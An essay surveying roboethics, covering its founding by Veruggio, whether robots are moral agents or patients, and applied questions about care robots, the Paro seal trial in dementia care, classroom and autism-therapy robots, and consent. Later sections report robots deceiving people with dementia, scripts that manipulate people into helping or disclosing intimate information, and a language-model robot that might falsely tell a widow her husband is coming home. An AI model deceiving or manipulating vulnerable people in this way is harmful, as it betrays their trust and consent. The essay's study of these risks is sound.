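# Roboethics: applied ethics, or an inquiry into whether robots are moral agents and moral patients

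## Where roboethics came from and what it first left out

Roboethics is the study of the ethical questions that robots raise. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian robotics researcher, coined the name in 2002 and launched the field at a symposium in Sanremo in 2004. He had in mind the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, such as an engineer deciding how much a machine may do unsupervised or a hospital deciding whether to put one on a ward. Philosophers have since added two more general questions: whether a robot can itself act rightly or wrongly, and whether anyone can wrong a robot. People still disagree about how these questions bear on the engineer's and the hospital's decisions.

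### Some terms

Bryson (2010) defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action. This definition is broad, and Bryson accepts that it includes a digital assistant that listens and talks to someone. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, holds that a robot must have a physical body. He defines robotics as the engineering of physical machines that sense and act in the world, and artificial intelligence as a family of computing techniques that can run inside a robot or in a service with no body. The body matters to ethics because a machine that moves can hit people, block their way or touch them, however simple its software. Most writers on roboethics have machines with bodies in mind. A social robot is one designed to engage people through speech, gesture, expression or touch, such as the robotic dog AIBO.

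Applied ethics uses general moral principles to make recommendations in a practical field. In medical ethics, for instance, people start from a principle such as informed consent and ask what it requires of a surgeon.

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong and, on most accounts, whom others can hold responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and therefore owe consideration for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both. An infant is a patient but not an agent. A parent who neglects a baby wrongs him, but the baby does nothing wrong when he pulls his sister's hair. A hammer is neither, and someone who smashes a borrowed hammer wrongs only its owner. Moral standing is a being's place in moral deliberation, and much of the argument about robots is over whether they have any.

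Finally, ontology is an account of what kinds of things there are and what a given thing is. Whether AIBO is a toy, an appliance, a companion or something that doesn't have a name yet is an ontological question.

### Sanremo and the Roadmap

Roboticists had begun to meet philosophers a few years before the field had a name. The earliest event that Veruggio lists in its prehistory is a 2001 Italian-Japanese workshop in Tokyo, "Humanoids: a Techno-Ontological approach". Early in 2004, Scuola di Robotica, an organisation in Genoa, ran the Sanremo symposium and invited lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers to work with the engineers. Veruggio liked the word "roboethics" partly because it recalls "bioethics". A World Robot Declaration, issued in Fukuoka, Japan, in February 2004, included the expectation that the next generation of robots would be "partners" to human beings, a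 word that already implies a view about what kind of thing a robot is.

In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project to map the new field. Its participants spent almost a week in Genoa in February and March 2006, and more than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the resulting *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), which Veruggio presented as a first and incomplete release. He wanted roboticists to face the ethics of their work before shocking events or public alarm forced them to, as had happened to nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists.

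The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes in the robotics community after Sanremo. Some thought their work was purely technical and took no interest in ethics. Some cared about near-term matters such as help for elderly people, and others about long-term ones. The long-term concern she had in mind was the gap between rich and poor countries or between young and old, and it did not include the standing of robots.

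The contributors to Veruggio's Roadmap looked ten years ahead, which was as far as they thought they could reasonably infer from the robotics of 2006. Veruggio therefore called it premature to discuss whether robots might develop consciousness, free will, a sense of dignity or emotions. So the Roadmap would not examine whether people must stop regarding robots as slaves, or whether they owe robots the respect and rights they owe human workers, though he knew that a literature on such questions existed. He also left aside the "artificial ethics" of the robot itself and focused on the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users. He considered other issues more pressing, including military robots held by only one side, terrorism, and implants that augment the body. He also thought roboethics had to take root in society before anyone would have the basis for building ethics into a robot's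 control system.

The postponement combined a judgement about priorities with a ten-year forecast, which expired in 2016. It left open whether a robot could one day be conscious or have rights. But putting off questions about respect for robots until robots are conscious assumes that respect depends on consciousness or something like it. Anyone who thought that people's relations with a machine could be enough to give it some claim on them had no reason to accept the postponement, even in 2006.

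The method was that of a catalogue. Veruggio and his colleagues sorted robotics into eight fields, from humanoids and factory robots to military machines and toys, and listed benefits, problems and recommendations under each. They gave priority to applied issues over what he called "theoretical generality". In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper of the same year, Veruggio offered the entry on humanoids as a sample. Its recommendations, which he addressed to working groups inside standards committees, are concrete:

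- Operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee that it will behave correctly.
- Robots should have serial numbers, as cars do, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box.
- Makers should provide encryption for the personal data a robot gathers, and hardware or software keys against misuse.

An engineer can act on all of this without any opinion about robot minds. It is harder to stay neutral about the psychological problems the entry lists, which include attachment, fear, and "confusion between real and artificial". Calling that confusion a harm assumes that the robot counts as artificial rather than real. The Roadmap gives no argument for this assumption, though most readers in 2006 would not have asked for one.

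### What the founders thought a robot might be

Veruggio did record that people disagreed about this. In an article of December 2006, Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, set out four views that they had met among scientists and the public. (Fiorella Operto was his colleague at Scuola di Robotica.)

1. Robots are nothing but machines. They may be sophisticated and helpful, but they will never have consciousness or free will, or more autonomy than the designer put into them.
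2. Robots have an ethical dimension. José María Galván, who had written on "technoethics" before Sanremo, held that technology is one of the ways in which humankind sets itself apart from the animals, and no mere addition to human nature. A humanoid robot is then a symbolic device, as language is, through which people extend their powers and can act with charity.
3. Robots are moral agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi held that artificial agents can do good or evil, and can also be on the receiving end of it, whether or not they have free will, mental states or responsibility.
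4. Robots are a new species in the making. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on machine ethics, expected machines with consciences of their own, which would surpass people morally as well as intellectually.

These four views don't really answer the same question. Galván's is a thesis about technology and human nature, Hall's is a prediction, and Floridi's is largely a proposal about how to use the words "agent" and "patient". Someone could accept Floridi's proposal and still believe that every robot is nothing but a machine. But each view has consequences for what roboethics should study. Veruggio and Operto address only one case. They write that if robots are nothing but machines, roboethics is comparable to an applied ethics of engineering. If Floridi is right, roboethics would have to study the good and evil that robots do, and perhaps also what people do to robots. If Hall is right, ethicists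 have to prepare for something like a new population.

So the limits of the Roadmap fit the first view on the list best, though people with other views could also have had reasons to accept them. A follower of Hall, for example, could have agreed in 2006 that military robots were more urgent and that the new species could wait. But the founding documents contain both an open list of opinions about what robots are and a programme that makes most sense under one of them, and they do not explain how the two fit together.

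Veruggio and Operto's article appeared in *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* that also covered the wider questions. There, Sullins (2006) argued in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent. The paper directly after Veruggio and Operto's is by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who set none of their limits on the field.

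### Three meanings of "robot ethics"

Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, pointed out that "ethics in robotics" can mean at least three things. It can mean the ethics of the people who design and use robots, such as whether a hospital may hand a nurse's medicine round over to a machine. It can mean the ethical system inside the robot, such as how the machine should respond when a patient refuses a pill. Or it can mean the ethics of how people treat robots, such as whether it is wrong for the patient to kick the machine and, if so, whom the kick wrongs. In a second version of the paper, Asaro expanded on this third meaning, asking whether ethical agents might have duties towards robots and whether robots will have rights that humans ought to respect.

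Asaro wanted one framework for all three because he saw them as aspects of a single problem of how to distribute responsibility in what he calls a socio-technical system, meaning the machines together with the people around them. The driver of a car, for example, takes most of the responsibility for a dangerous technology, and when engineers automate the driving, they take over that responsibility. Someone who looked only at the conduct of individual humans, or only at the car's program, would miss this transfer.

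Asaro also rejected the idea that everything which acts is either a full moral agent or none at all. He gave the example of children, who cannot sign contracts and whom the law does not hold fully responsible for what they do, yet nobody regards them as mere mechanisms. He proposed a continuum on which robots might move by degrees, first into jobs where their choices have moral weight and later towards some ability to reason about those choices. The far end would be full agency, which would bring rights and might require consciousness or the capacity to feel pain. He warned against placing robots there too early, since people could then escape responsibility for what they do through robots.

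Asaro still put preventing harm ahead of determining the moral status of robots. His model was the law, which holds corporations accountable even though a corporation is not an individual moral agent. He thought this kind of legal reasoning lets people start practical work on the ethics of robotics before anyone has settled which moral theory is right or what moral agency "really is". He gave roboethics a much wider scope than Veruggio had, but his method was close to Veruggio's.

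Veruggio returned to the ambiguity in 2012 and also distinguished three meanings, but they differed from Asaro's. The first was the broad applied ethics he had championed from the start, which now included a worry about a "robotics divide" between those who benefit from robots and those who do not. The other two had shared a single heading in Asaro's scheme. In one, programmers give a robot a moral code, which it follows without any awareness that the code is a moral one. In the other, a robot would reason about ethics self-consciously and choose its own course. It would then be a full moral agent, and the robot, not its designers, would be responsible for what it did. The distinction is useful because trusting a machine to obey a good rule is quite different from trusting a being that understands why the rule is good. Veruggio's scheme thus made room for robots as moral agents, but it had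 no separate category for Asaro's question about how people treat robots, which concerns robots as moral patients.

### How the field widened

Others had long asked whether robots could be moral patients. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, by way of Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which a Humanity League protests against the exploitation of robots. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces how scholars took up this theme and is the source for most of the steps below.

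- 1964: The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might become a real problem much sooner than people expected.
- 1999: Floridi proposed that every information entity, which would presumably include a computer, has a minimal moral claim.
- 2004 to 2006: Veruggio launched roboethics, and Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen launched the neighbouring field of machine ethics. Both groups left the treatment of robots out of their programmes.
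- 2009 and 2010: Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, urged ethicists to start from how robots appear to people. Bryson argued from the opposite corner that people should build and market robots as slaves, and that the law should regard them as such.
- 2011: *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots* (2011), a survey in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, still had no discussion of whether robots might one day claim rights. Its writers said that they had chosen to omit it.
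- 2012: David Gunkel published *The Machine Question*, a book on machines as agents and as patients. A symposium of the same name took place in Birmingham that July, with proceedings edited by Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance (2012), in *The Machine Question*.
- 2017: The European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of a legal status of "electronic persons", and Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot, Sophia.
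- 2018: Gunkel published *Robot Rights*, the first book on that topic alone.

Harris worked from 294 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities, which he and a colleague had identified in an earlier review. The cumulative number of publications began to grow roughly exponentially sometime between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Harris concedes that part of this rise follows the growth of academic publishing. He also suggests other causes, such as a few influential authors, the spread of the technology and news events, but nobody has tested these hypotheses.

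Harris's keyword counts give some idea of how much of the debate over whether anyone can wrong a robot came out of roboethics. The word "roboethics" occurs in 38 of the 270 texts that he could search, or about 14 per cent. Leaving out each author's own works, Veruggio's name occurs in about 8 per cent, Coeckelbergh's in about 25 and Gunkel's in about 28. The evidence is rough, because Harris did not check the hits one by one and a name in a bibliography need not mean influence. He had also selected the texts for their interest in a question that Veruggio had set aside, so a low count for Veruggio is not very surprising. The debate still seems to have grown up largely beside roboethics and joined it later. Harris adds that the early exclusions may explain why so many later writers complain that scholars had neglected the subject.

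In the newer literature, Küçükuncular also separates two questions that the Roadmap postponed together: whether a system is conscious, and how people will respond to one that seems conscious. A robot's gaze, nearness and touch can lead people to treat it as conscious whether or not it is. A care home that buys a social robot today has to deal with that response now, so the second question can't be put off for ten years.

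People now working on these questions disagree about method as much as about robots. Those who hold to the original conception treat roboethics as applied ethics. They think someone with sound principles and a good knowledge of the care home or the classroom can give advice without first deciding what a robot is. Coeckelbergh, and later Johanna Seibt with her call for a "robophilosophy", reply that ethicists who skip that work do not yet know what they are giving advice about, whether that is the robot itself or what happens between it and the people who deal with it.

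## The view that roboethics is applied ethics: elder care, schools and therapy

People who treat roboethics as applied ethics start from decisions that must be made soon, such as whether a care-home manager should let a machine lift residents out of bed, or whether a head teacher should put a talking robot in a class of six-year-olds. Torras takes this approach in *Ethics of Social Robotics* and classes robot ethics as a subarea of applied ethics.

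The people these decisions affect are easy to identify. The German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, reports in *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) that about 3.4 million people in Germany received care in 2017, provided by 1.15 million staff in nursing services and four to five million relatives. Harm could also come soon. A machine strong enough to lift a man could crush him, and a home that buys one may cut its night staff in the next budget. People can act on ethical advice straight away, by refusing a purchase, adding a clause to a contract or asking a resident what she wants.

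The best argument for the view, though, is probably that if ethicists held back their advice until they had settled what a robot is, the manager would have to decide without it. Nobody has a test for machine consciousness that everyone accepts, and there may never be one. Medicine offers a precedent, since doctors ask patients for informed consent, with good reason, even though philosophers still disagree about what makes someone a person. But the argument only covers questions that people can answer without settling what a robot is, and we have to go through the cases to find out how many of those there are.

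### From a use to a recommendation

The method has four steps. Here is how they might go for the lifting machine.

1. Describe the use, including what people do around the machine. A nurse who moves a resident from her bed to a wheelchair also explains what is happening and calms her down. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, two British researchers who have written widely on robot ethics, argued that carers and residents come to trust each other through exactly these "dull and dirty" tasks. A description that covered only the lift would leave this out.
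2. Name everyone affected. This means the resident, the nurse with a bad back, the relatives who visit, and the residents down the corridor who may now get more or less of the nurse's time. The German Ethics Council also asks who answers for what. The carer and the resident decide together about the lift, the home and the developers answer for the machine, and politicians and insurers answer for who can have one.
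3. Bring principles or a theory of care to bear. The Council's list includes the resident's well-being, her self-determination, her identity and relationships, and her privacy and modesty.
4. Recommend something. In this case, the home should offer the resident the machine, tell her what happens if she refuses it, let her choose whether the nurse stays in the room, and ask her again in a month.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Torras lists seven families of moral theory that bear on robots, from utilitarianism to religious ethics, and thinks no single one can handle every issue. She reports that most roboticists work with a mixture, deriving some rules from principles and inferring other guidelines from particular situations. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain that principles alone are awkward because they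 are too general to fit a complicated case without interpretation, and they conflict more often as their number grows.

Modesty, for example, can count for or against using a machine, depending on the person, and the only way to find out is to ask. The Council cites studies in which many people welcomed a carer's presence even while they washed, and others in which people found it deeply disturbing and would have been relieved to have a machine instead. *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Social Robots in the Fourth Age* argues more generally that people should evaluate these machines context by context instead of being for or against robots in care.

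### Objections to robots in elder care

One of the earliest attacks on care robots used this same method. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, went through the jobs that roboticists had proposed for robots in aged care and judged each of them by what it would do for older people. (Robert Sparrow is a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow was an aged-care consultant.)

They doubted that most of it would work. The robots of 2006 could not reliably find their way around a house. Hospitals already had hoists, and frail people had walking frames and alarm pendants. Robot cleaners looked more plausible, but an old person's home tends to be full of treasured possessions, and she might trip over the machine. This part of their case depends heavily on what robots could do in 2006. Robert Sparrow conceded in *Robots in aged care* that progress may overtake any particular pessimistic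 estimate of what robots will be able to do.

Their other arguments would still apply if the robots worked perfectly. One is that care providers are under pressure to save money, so when a robot takes over the cleaning, they will most likely cut the cleaner's hours rather than pay her to sit and talk. The resident would then see fewer people. Contact with other people matters to an older person's well-being, and someone who is isolated may look forward to a chat with the cleaner.

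Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, objected that this is a slippery slope whose likelihood nobody has established. He wanted ethicists to consider what could stop the slide as well as what could start it. That seems fair, since the Sparrows' conclusion is a prediction, and a rule on minimum staffing could keep it from coming true. But Prescott's point doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Counting staff hours in care homes before and after they bought robots could largely settle the matter.

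The Sparrows also argued that it is "actually unethical, to attempt to substitute robot simulacra for genuine social interaction". If they are right, a robot companion would be objectionable even in a well-staffed home whose residents enjoyed it. This claim is much stronger than the economic argument and, unlike that argument, depends on a contrast between simulated and genuine company.

They also thought the whole project of solving the "problem" of old people with machines was disrespectful, and connected it with a long history of putting old people in institutions. Their proposed test was therefore whether older people would want the robots after deliberating about it together. In a German survey that the Council cites, researchers asked the general public about a hypothetical robot that worked well. Three quarters approved of one that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, 65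 per cent of one that helps them up after a fall, and half of one that helps them to the toilet. The respondents were members of the public answering a questionnaire about a machine that did not exist, rather than older people deliberating together, so the survey doesn't show whether such robots would pass the Sparrows' test. But the answers suggest that older people might accept some of these robots and refuse others.

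The Sharkeys' objections are more about what a robot does to the person it cares for. They divided care robots into those that assist people, monitor them or keep them company, and each kind raises its own worries. A robot that monitors an old man may let him stay at home longer, but it also intrudes on his privacy and can restrict his liberty. The Council adds that his daughter may visit less once she knows the robot would raise the alarm. A companion robot may deceive him, or infantilise him because it resembles a toy. The Sharkeys did not want to keep robots out of care, however, and thought that with foresight and good guidelines robots could make older people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others.

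Should a robot obey a resident who tells it to leave him on the floor? Torras sees this as a balance between the robot's usefulness in monitoring his health and his right to run his own life, including the right to refuse treatment. How much control he should have depends partly on his state of mind, which is hard to assess and changes over time. For the same reason, she would not let a robot touch people without telling and consulting them first. The Council likewise warns that a resident may feel like an object if a robot moves her without her consent.

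Some researchers answer the charge of infantilisation by pointing to how people with dementia behave. In one study the Council describes, people with advanced dementia watched a robot dog and talked about it and to it, but hesitated to touch it. This looks more like making up their own minds than being reduced to children. But infantilisation also depends on how others come to see the person. A grandson who finds his grandmother cuddling a toy seal may start talking to her as if she were four, whatever she thinks of the seal.

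### Designing a robot around care

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe built on these objections by asking what a robot would have to be like for care to remain good once the robot was in use. Her approach, care-centred value-sensitive design, combines two older ideas. One comes from computer ethics. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* explains that no technology is morally neutral, because its features promote some values and hinder others, so designers should treat values as requirements from the start.

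The other is the ethics of care, and in particular the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto. Care ethicists think that morality is mainly a practice of attending to particular people, and only secondarily a matter of applying rules. Tronto divided care into phases and matched each with a moral quality:

- Caring about someone means noticing that she has a need, which takes attentiveness.
- Taking care of it means accepting that one has to do something, which takes responsibility.
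- Caregiving is the work itself, which takes competence.
- Care-receiving is the response of the person cared for, and the carer needs responsiveness to see whether the care was any good.

She later added "caring with", the mutual trust and solidarity of citizens who look after one another.

The phases help because robots tend to affect some more than others. My Spoon, a robot that feeds people, may do the caregiving competently. But a nurse who feeds an old woman also notices that she has stopped eating, suspects a sore tooth and calls the dentist. If the home treats the robot as a replacement for the nurse, the woman is still fed, but no one notices such problems. A designer could let the woman start and stop the spoon herself, and the home could have someone eat with her. Even a bib or a steadier spoon has some moral importance because, as the Council mentions, food spilled on someone's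 clothes can change how other people see her.

This framework gives engineers more to work on than the Sparrows' blanket rejection of substitution does. Pirni and colleagues criticise it because they think a care ethic without principles gives too little justification for its recommendations and is hard to translate into a machine. They want to add two guiding principles, autonomy and vulnerability. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* proposes extending the framework to emotional labour, the work carers do to manage their own and other people's feelings.

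A more worrying problem is that hardly anyone seems to have tried the approach. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that it was widely acclaimed but that no known empirical study had followed it. Other work had extended it or cited it as related work. The approach gives a sensible list of things to look at, but there is little evidence so far that robots designed this way are better for anyone.

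### The German Ethics Council's advice

The Council's report is a good example of the applied view in an official form. Its yardstick is "good care", which it takes to involve two tasks. One is to preserve or restore the abilities that people need to run their own lives. The other is to do this within a personal relationship. A robot should therefore complement what carers do and not replace it. Among the recommendations are the following:

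- Developers should involve people who need care, and the nurses who look after them, from the development phase on.
- Before a robot becomes standard in regular care, there should be sufficient evidence that it improves the quality of care.
- It should always be clear which person or institution is responsible for a robot, and victims of accidents should have reliable compensation, for instance through liability that a company cannot disclaim.
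- Money for robots should not come out of other areas of care or out of efforts to improve conditions for carers.
- Care guidelines should state which tasks a robot may take over, wholly or partly, and which should stay free of robots.
- Care homes should consider each resident's own preferences and acceptance, as well as the measurable benefits.

Some of this answers the Sparrows directly. The fourth recommendation could stop Prescott's slippery slope if governments and insurers enforced it. When a resident can't give informed consent, the Council wants relatives, nurses and doctors to work out together what the resident would have wanted.

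The Council's advice on companion robots is less definite. It thinks that in care, the benefits of treating a robot as a kind of partner probably outweigh the harms. Doing so may motivate someone to do her daily tasks or help her open up to other people. But someone who has become strongly attached to a robot may be badly disappointed when it breaks or the home replaces it, and at worst may become depressed. The Council found that the evidence does not support any general rule, so it asks carers to watch closely how each relationship develops. It also insists that nobody use robots to deceive or manipulate residents. But it does not explain how a nurse can tell when a comforting illusion has become a deception, which is a serious gap for wards that already use companion robots such as robot seals.

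### What a robot seal does for people with dementia

The seal is usually Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of Paro with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes around Brisbane.

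The researchers assigned whole homes to three groups at random, so that residents in one group would not come across the other group's seals. In nine homes, 138 residents got a Paro, a robotic seal, for fifteen minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents got a Paro on the same schedule but with the robotics switched off, which made it a plush toy. In the other nine, 137 residents got their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a short scripted introduction, left the resident to do as they liked with it, and came back to collect it. Trained coders measured engagement, mood and agitation from video recordings, and care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

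The table gives the differences between the groups over the ten weeks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the trial did not establish a difference.

| Outcome | Paro compared with plush toy | Paro compared with usual care | Plush toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | no seal to look at | no seal to look at |
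| Talking positively to or about it | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | no seal to talk to | no seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Neutral expression | 0.50 (−1.86 to 2.86) | −3.09 (−5.72 to −0.45) | −3.58 (−5.91 to −1.26) |
| Reduction in agitation, from video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
| Agitation score, from staff | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) | −0.90 (−5.92 to 4.11) |

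The robotics clearly made the seal more interesting to look at, an effect of medium size by the usual convention (0.61 standard deviations). The effect on talking was small (0.29). Paro also did better than usual care on pleasure and on agitation in the videos, but these effects were even smaller (0.20 and 0.12), and the staff saw no difference in agitation. Moyle and colleagues could not show that Paro did better than the toy on mood or agitation. The two may not be equally good, since the interval for pleasure leaves room for a real advantage, but the result makes the price of a robot harder to justify.

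In the secondary results, residents with Paro showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in the first and fifth weeks, and more than those with the toy in the fifth. The difference was no longer significant by the tenth week. With so many comparisons, some will be significant by chance, so this finding is weak evidence. Still, a ward that introduces a Paro has reason to watch for anger in the first few weeks.

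Other evidence is similarly mixed. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* pools two trials of Paro and finds a modest reduction in agitation compared with standard care (0.32 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.61). Across four trials, it finds no effect on depression. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, reports that in some trials people did worse with a robot on certain measures, such as irritability. It also describes a further analysis of the Paro group in the Brisbane trial, in which residents who were less agitated to begin with engaged more with the seal. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that such findings led to advice to use Paro only with people whose agitation is low or moderate.

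The most agitated residents seem to benefit least from the seal, though they are the ones an overworked ward would most like to calm with it. The Brisbane trial also tested the use that critics fear, in which staff hand over the seal and leave. The Council thinks that robots help when they are part of contact between people, but a trial of solitary sessions can't test that view.

### When a seal deceives someone

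The trial leaves the question of deception open, because a video of a resident smiling is not evidence of what she believes. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) used published studies to investigate whether such deception occurs and which features of a robot cause it. They used the philosopher John Danaher's definition, under which a robot deceives when the signals it gives create a misleading impression.

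The reviewers' search produced 991 papers, which they narrowed down to 26 studies of people with dementia who met a physical robot. Some saw the robot for five minutes and others lived with it for months. The reviewers read 81 papers in full and excluded 36 because they did not describe how people with dementia perceived or responded to the robot, a striking omission given that the purpose of these robots is to get a response.

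Wang and colleagues identified three kinds of design feature that might contribute to deception and one that might break the illusion, but the studies did not provide enough evidence to say which particular features deceive people. The researchers also found six recurring patterns in how people responded, but could not say with confidence which of them showed that people were being deceived.

The trouble is partly how to define deception. Suppose that a resident strokes the robot seal and asks whether it has had its dinner. Andreas Matthias holds that a robot deceives when it suggests a mental or emotional capacity it does not have, so by his definition the seal deceives her whatever she believes. For Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, it deceives her only if its design leads her to believe that it is a real animal. She may believe that, she may be playing, as people do with dolls, or her belief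 may change from one hour to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest using the psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic responses and slower, reflective thought to separate a false belief from mere emotional engagement. That seems sensible, but the distinction may be hardest to apply to the people it is meant for, because dementia damages reflective thought.

Carers already tell untruths to people with dementia. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he began telling her that he was going shopping. Ethicists of dementia care have ranked such practices. The mildest are distracting someone or going along with her mistaken belief, and the most serious are outright lies, which they accept only as a last resort to protect her from harm. A ward could apply the same ranking to the robot seal. If a resident asks about the seal's dinner, a nurse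 might go along with it. If the resident asks directly whether the seal is alive, the nurse might tell her the truth unless this would harm her.

The comparison is limited because the husband chose his words for one woman on one occasion and could stop if they no longer helped, whereas a robot gives the same lifelike signals to everyone all day. The seal can't make the judgement that the husband made, so a person has to keep making it. Wang and colleagues also point out that carers and researchers have mostly decided what deception is acceptable without asking people with dementia. The Sparrows made the same complaint about care robots in general.

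### Robots in the classroom

Children raise a difficulty that old people do not, because they are still growing up. A restriction that protects a child today may prevent her from learning to protect herself. The Sharkeys asked whether a robot should stop a child who is about to run into heavy traffic, and almost everyone would say yes. But a robot that stopped her from climbing a tree, arguing with a friend or handing in bad homework would deprive her of experiences that children learn from. Torras calls this the key dilemma of education and thinks it arises again with robots.

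A head teacher could use the same four steps as the care-home manager. Suppose the robot will practise reading with one pupil at a time in a corner of the classroom. The people affected are the pupil, the rest of the class, the teacher and the parents. Two problems are likely to come up almost immediately.

The first is confidentiality. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reports that children have told robots secrets that they would not share with an adult. A teacher needs to know if a girl tells the reading robot that her father hits her, but not if she tells it which boy she likes. The school has to decide who can listen to the recordings instead of relying on the manufacturer's default settings. It also has to tell the children who can listen, in words they understand, and arrange for an adult to hear about serious cases. Torras also cites the question of how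 children would feel if their parents knew what they were doing all the time.

The other problem is that a robot is easier company than other children. It never loses patience or laughs at a mistake, which is good for a child who is nervous about reading, but a child who gets used to this may lose interest in other children. Torras calls this the "lotus eater" problem and thinks it could be especially harmful to children, because they learn to empathise by spending time with family and peers. She describes it as a risk, not an established effect. A school could limit the risk by keeping sessions short and having children use the robot in pairs.

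On these grounds, the case for a robot teacher is weaker than the case for a reading aid. A teacher has to notice which child is unhappy, keep order fairly and judge when a risk is worth taking. Torras warns that a machine that misreads someone's mood can do real damage, and compares such machines to lie detectors, which were much more likely to stigmatise the innocent than to identify the guilty. A robot that mistook a tired pupil for a defiant one could do similar damage, and the pupil, unlike an adult, can't get up and leave.

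### Therapy for autistic children

Therapists use social robots with autistic children partly because they hope the children will find a robot easier to deal with than a person. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shamsuddin and colleagues in which one boy spent about fifteen minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He showed behaviours associated with autism less often with the robot than in class, and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher.

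This is very little evidence, since it comes from one child meeting something new in a short planned session, which differs from a classroom in many ways besides the robot. A patient adult might have had the same effect. Randomised trials are a better guide, and *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* reports that in the trials with autistic children, many measures changed no more with a robot than without one. It is also debatable whether fewer autistic behaviours should count as success. If a boy flaps his hands because it calms him, stopping may distress him, even if his teacher finds it a relief.

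Berzuk and colleagues take up an ethical problem that Shamsuddin and colleagues themselves raised. A child might become permanently attached to the robot and come to prefer it to people. The benefits of the treatment may only appear after extended contact, which also produces attachment, so a therapist can't count on getting the benefits without the risk by keeping the sessions few.

She can be clear about what the robot is for. If the aim is for the boy to get on better with people, eye contact with the robot is only a means, and she should measure his eye contact with his teacher and his sister. If that improves, the attachment may have been worth it. If he only gets better at being with the robot, the therapy has failed at its aim, however happy he looks. She should also plan how the sessions will end before they begin, since he may take the loss of the robot as the loss of a friend. Replacing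 the therapist raises the same question of money as in elder care. Using the robot alongside a therapist is different from using it to employ fewer therapists, even if the machine is the same.

### Whether anyone can consent to a social robot

Much of the advice so far relies on asking people what they want. Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Manitoba, doubt that this is enough. Consent is informed when someone understands what she is agreeing to, including the risks, and decides freely. The group asks whether people know enough about what social robots can do to them, and whether that knowledge would help.

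On the first question, they point out that people can't reliably judge a robot's abilities from its appearance. A robot that shuts its eyes can still record through cameras elsewhere in its body. A robot salesman could in principle read the tiny movements of a customer's face and search her public social media while talking to her. People expect to affect those who affect them, and a robot gives them the false impression that they are affecting it.

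Berzuk and colleagues argue that a moving, face-like object triggers responses that people have from infancy, and that people may be unable to resist these responses even when they know exactly how the robot works. People also cry over film characters they know don't exist. The evidence cited includes a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script that matched their cultural background, and another that got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. In other experiments, people followed a robot's instructions to pour orange juice over a plant or took a wrong turn during an evacuation.

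Berzuk and colleagues admit that researchers often script and stage such experiments to exaggerate the effect, sometimes with robots that could not work in ordinary life. A more general objection is that waiters and salespeople smile for money, and the smile works even though everybody knows this, yet nobody thinks it makes consent to buying a dessert impossible. Berzuk and colleagues would reply that a waiter is open to influence in return and can't calculate his smile from a database. I think the argument succeeds as a warning that consent can't be the only safeguard, but it does not show that consent to a social robot is worthless.

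The Brisbane trial suggests a partial remedy. Moyle and colleagues got written consent from each resident, or from the next of kin if the resident could not give it, and then asked for the resident's spoken assent at every session. Asking each time takes little effort, and it lets a resident who couldn't foresee how she would feel about a robot seal after a month refuse it later, even after the consent form has been signed.

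Robots that run on language models make consent even harder, because nobody can list in advance what they will say. Paro can only make a seal's noises, but a talking robot might tell a widow that her husband will be home soon, without having considered, as a nurse would, whether saying so was kind. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, warns that a physical body may make such falsehoods more persuasive, since people already tend to conform to what social robots tell them. She also mentions a possible benefit, citing a study in which people's distress fell over fifteen days of cognitive behavioural therapy delivered by a robot with a language model.

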